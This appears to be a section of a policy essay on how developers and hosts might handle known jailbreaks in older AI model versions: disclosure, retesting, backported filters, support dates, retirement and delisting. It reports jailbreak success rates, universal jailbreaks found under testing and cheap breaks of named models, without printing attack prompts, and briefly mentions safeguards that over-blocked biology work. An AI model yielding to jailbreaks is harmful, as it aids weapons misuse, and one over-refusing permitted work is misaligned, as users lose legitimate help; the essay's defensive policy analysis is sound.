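### Publishing weaknesses for each version

If developers had to publish the known weaknesses of each version, customers could at least make an informed choice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar, a clearinghouse that would publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. The reported time would keep growing for an old version that nobody intended to fix.

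Independent testers already publish some of this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models. It puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also measures whether a model answers harmless requests, so a developer can't get a good score by making its model refuse everything.

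The official standards require less. Under EN 304 223, an AI security standard from the European standards organisation ETSI, developers publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and tell the businesses that operate their models about security updates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that such policies cover weaknesses in AI models. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. A company could follow both without publishing a list of the jailbreaks it has left unfixed in each version.

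The developer of a hosted model could publish information about a known jailbreak on the page that lists retirement dates. The entry would need to include the model version, the type of harm, the success rate, the date of the last test and whether a classifier now blocks the jailbreak. For an open-weight model, the same information could go on the download page, though people who got the model from a repackager might not see it.

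The main objection is that attackers would use the list to find the version with the highest failure rate, for example to get help with a chemical weapon. Publishers can reduce this danger by leaving out the prompts, as Gray Swan does with its test questions, and by waiting until a fix is ready. Waiting doesn't help with open-weight models, because some people will never install the fix. But attackers can already download models with the refusals removed, so the list would probably help customers more than attackers. Developers could reasonably tell only governments and hosts about a jailbreak that gives exceptional help with mass-casualty weapons.

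### Retesting old versions

A safety test's result becomes less informative as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same. CNAS reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method, and in April its staff found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. These were different companies' defences, so the times aren't directly comparable. Still, nobody should assume that a version that passed its tests in January would still pass in December.

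NIST's guidance on secure development of generative AI recommends testing models frequently for new weaknesses. Under ETSI's standard, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and anyone planning to use an already released model has to rerun its evaluations. Those rules work well when something changes or a new customer arrives, but less well for an old version that the same businesses have used for two years.

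Jailbreak results depend heavily on the test used. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes a common measure, the "Resilience Gap", which compares a model's safety with and without jailbreaks. In the later version of that benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, but FAR.AI's attackers got past its safeguards almost every time. A developer that could choose its own test would have an incentive to choose the easier one.

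Frequent testing could seriously burden small developers. A test can cost very little when a model is weak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break in the same tests, and a company must pay for much more work to show that its model is hard to break.

A duty could therefore require large developers to retest every version they still host, perhaps twice a year, and smaller ones to test only against newly published jailbreaks that cause serious harm. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its developer doesn't have to do the testing. A government institute could test the most popular old models and publish the results, which would be fairer than expecting a university group to test its 2023 model indefinitely.

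### Backporting filters

Patching is the mildest response CNAS lists, and for an old hosted version it would usually mean adding a classifier. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that contains only defences some developers already run in production. If governments applied a standard like that to every version on sale, developers would have to add any missing defences to old versions or stop selling those versions.

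ETSI's standard already partly covers this. Developers must provide security updates where possible and have a plan for reducing the risk where they can't. However, "where possible" is open to interpretation, and a developer might argue that a filter strict enough to work would make the old version useless to some customers.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier for others to install, and Casper and colleagues think doing so can be very valuable. A duty to publish one would mainly help businesses that want to run the model safely but can't build their own classifier. It would be reasonable to exempt hobbyists and university groups.

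The strongest reason for caution is that a new filter may break products that customers have already tested. A first attempt can easily block too much, as Fable 5's biology safeguards did before Anthropic loosened them in August. For less urgent jailbreaks, a developer could first run the new filter without blocking anything, tell each customer which of its requests the filter would have stopped, and start blocking a few weeks later. A jailbreak that elicits help with biological weapons would justify blocking immediately.

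Researchers may also get different results from the same model version before and after a filter is backported to it. Developers could mostly solve this by publishing the dates of filter changes and giving approved researchers access without the filters.

### End-of-support dates

ETSI's standard for connected consumer products, EN 303 645, requires manufacturers to publish how long they will provide security updates, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act normally sets a minimum of five years. ETSI's AI standard sets no fixed support period. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends planning how to phase out AI systems safely, but leaves the dates to each organisation.

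Customers can tell from a retirement date when a hosted model will stop working, but not how long the developer will keep fixing its jailbreaks. Anthropic no longer updates its legacy models, for example, but customers can still use them. A developer could promise to respond to serious jailbreaks until a stated date and then either switch the model off or require customers to accept the risk in writing.

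Five years of required support would be much too long for most hosted models. Anthropic would have to support Opus 3 until March 2029, by which time few customers would want it. Requiring support for one year after release, or for as long as the developer sells the version if that is longer, would fit current practice better.

The developer of an open-weight model can't switch it off when support ends, so the end date would serve only as a warning. A charity still using the model after that date would know that nobody is looking for new problems. A university group with no money for support could state that it offers none. This wouldn't protect users, but they would know before building a product on the model.

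Researchers have good reason to worry about such dates. If supporting old models is expensive, developers may retire them sooner, and more published experiments will become impossible to repeat. Governments could avoid this by letting developers keep unsupported models available to approved researchers. Anthropic's application process for Opus 3 shows this is feasible. However, a developer could refuse applicants who are likely to criticise it, so an outside body should be able to review refusals.

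### Retirement above a threshold

Some jailbreaks could be serious enough to require taking the model version out of service. Casper and colleagues list pulling and replacing hazardous models among the measures that Elizabeth Seger (2024) and the UK AI Security Institute (2025) discuss for open-weight models. CNAS lists cutting off public access as a possible government response, after patching, broader safeguard changes, and limiting the model to users with verified identities. NIST's profile for generative AI recommends that organisations set criteria in advance for deactivating a system and review them regularly, but it doesn't give a threshold.

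Anthropic's scale could supply a threshold for when someone must act. For instance, a developer might have to retire a version if it couldn't block a level 3 jailbreak within 30 days. But the rule would need to use the jailbreak's score from the day somebody reported it. Otherwise, a developer could argue on day 29 that a competitor's new model gives the same help, so the jailbreak has fallen to level 0 and the duty no longer applies.

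The rule would mostly work as a threat and would rarely force anyone to retire a hosted model, since a classifier can normally block a particular jailbreak within 30 days. If a model's weights are downloadable, retiring it would mean that the developer stops distributing that version, but existing copies would remain. Anthropic lets assessors raise a score when no fix is likely soon, which could apply to almost any serious jailbreak of an open-weight model. A regulator that followed this literally would treat open models more harshly than hosted ones and achieve less by doing so.

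People who lose a model may also move to one with weaker safeguards. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, so a customer who replaced Opus 4.6 with a downloaded model could easily end up less safe. An attacker would find an alternative even more easily. FAR.AI, which subtitled its leaderboard "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", found that two of the four leading models it tested were cheap to break.

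This argument against retiring a single company's model is strong when the aim is to stop determined criminals, but weaker when the danger is to ordinary users. A homework app's owner who receives a retirement notice will probably switch to the replacement the developer suggests, and the children using the app will be better protected if that model is safer. The threshold for acting on harm to users could therefore be lower than the one for help with hacking, though most of the proposed scales set it higher.

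### Duties on hosts to warn or delist

Cloud companies and repositories can reach people whom the developer can't. ETSI's standard partly addresses this by requiring developers to notify the businesses that operate their models, and requiring those businesses to pass updates on to their users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would alert affected developers and governments. It would also need to alert hosts such as AWS, which may still be running a Claude version that Anthropic has retired.

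A duty to warn would be a small burden for large hosts. A cloud company could email every customer that had used a vulnerable version in the past month. It could also close the version to new customers until someone added a filter. Repositories such as Hugging Face often don't know who is running a model, but they can put a warning on its page and on the pages of known derivatives.

A duty to delist is much more drastic. Thiel had strong grounds to recommend it for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which offenders were using to make child abuse images, but most models with known jailbreaks have mainly lawful uses. If a jailbreak were enough to require removal, Hugging Face would have to delete almost every chatbot on the site.

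Governments could also misuse a power to remove lawful software. An official who disliked a model's political answers could nearly always find a jailbreak to cite as the reason for removing it. The Fable 5 order showed how quickly a government can act through a private letter, without publishing its evidence. In the United States, the First Amendment may also limit such a power. A federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that it protects computer source code, and a developer could try to extend that argument to model weights.

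A narrower rule could require a warning for any serious jailbreak but allow compulsory removal only for models built or mainly used for crime. The government would have to publish its reasons, and the developer and host would have the right to appeal to a court. In an emergency, an official could suspend a hosted version for a few days before the hearing. Suspending downloads from a repository would be harder to justify because it would shut out only new users.
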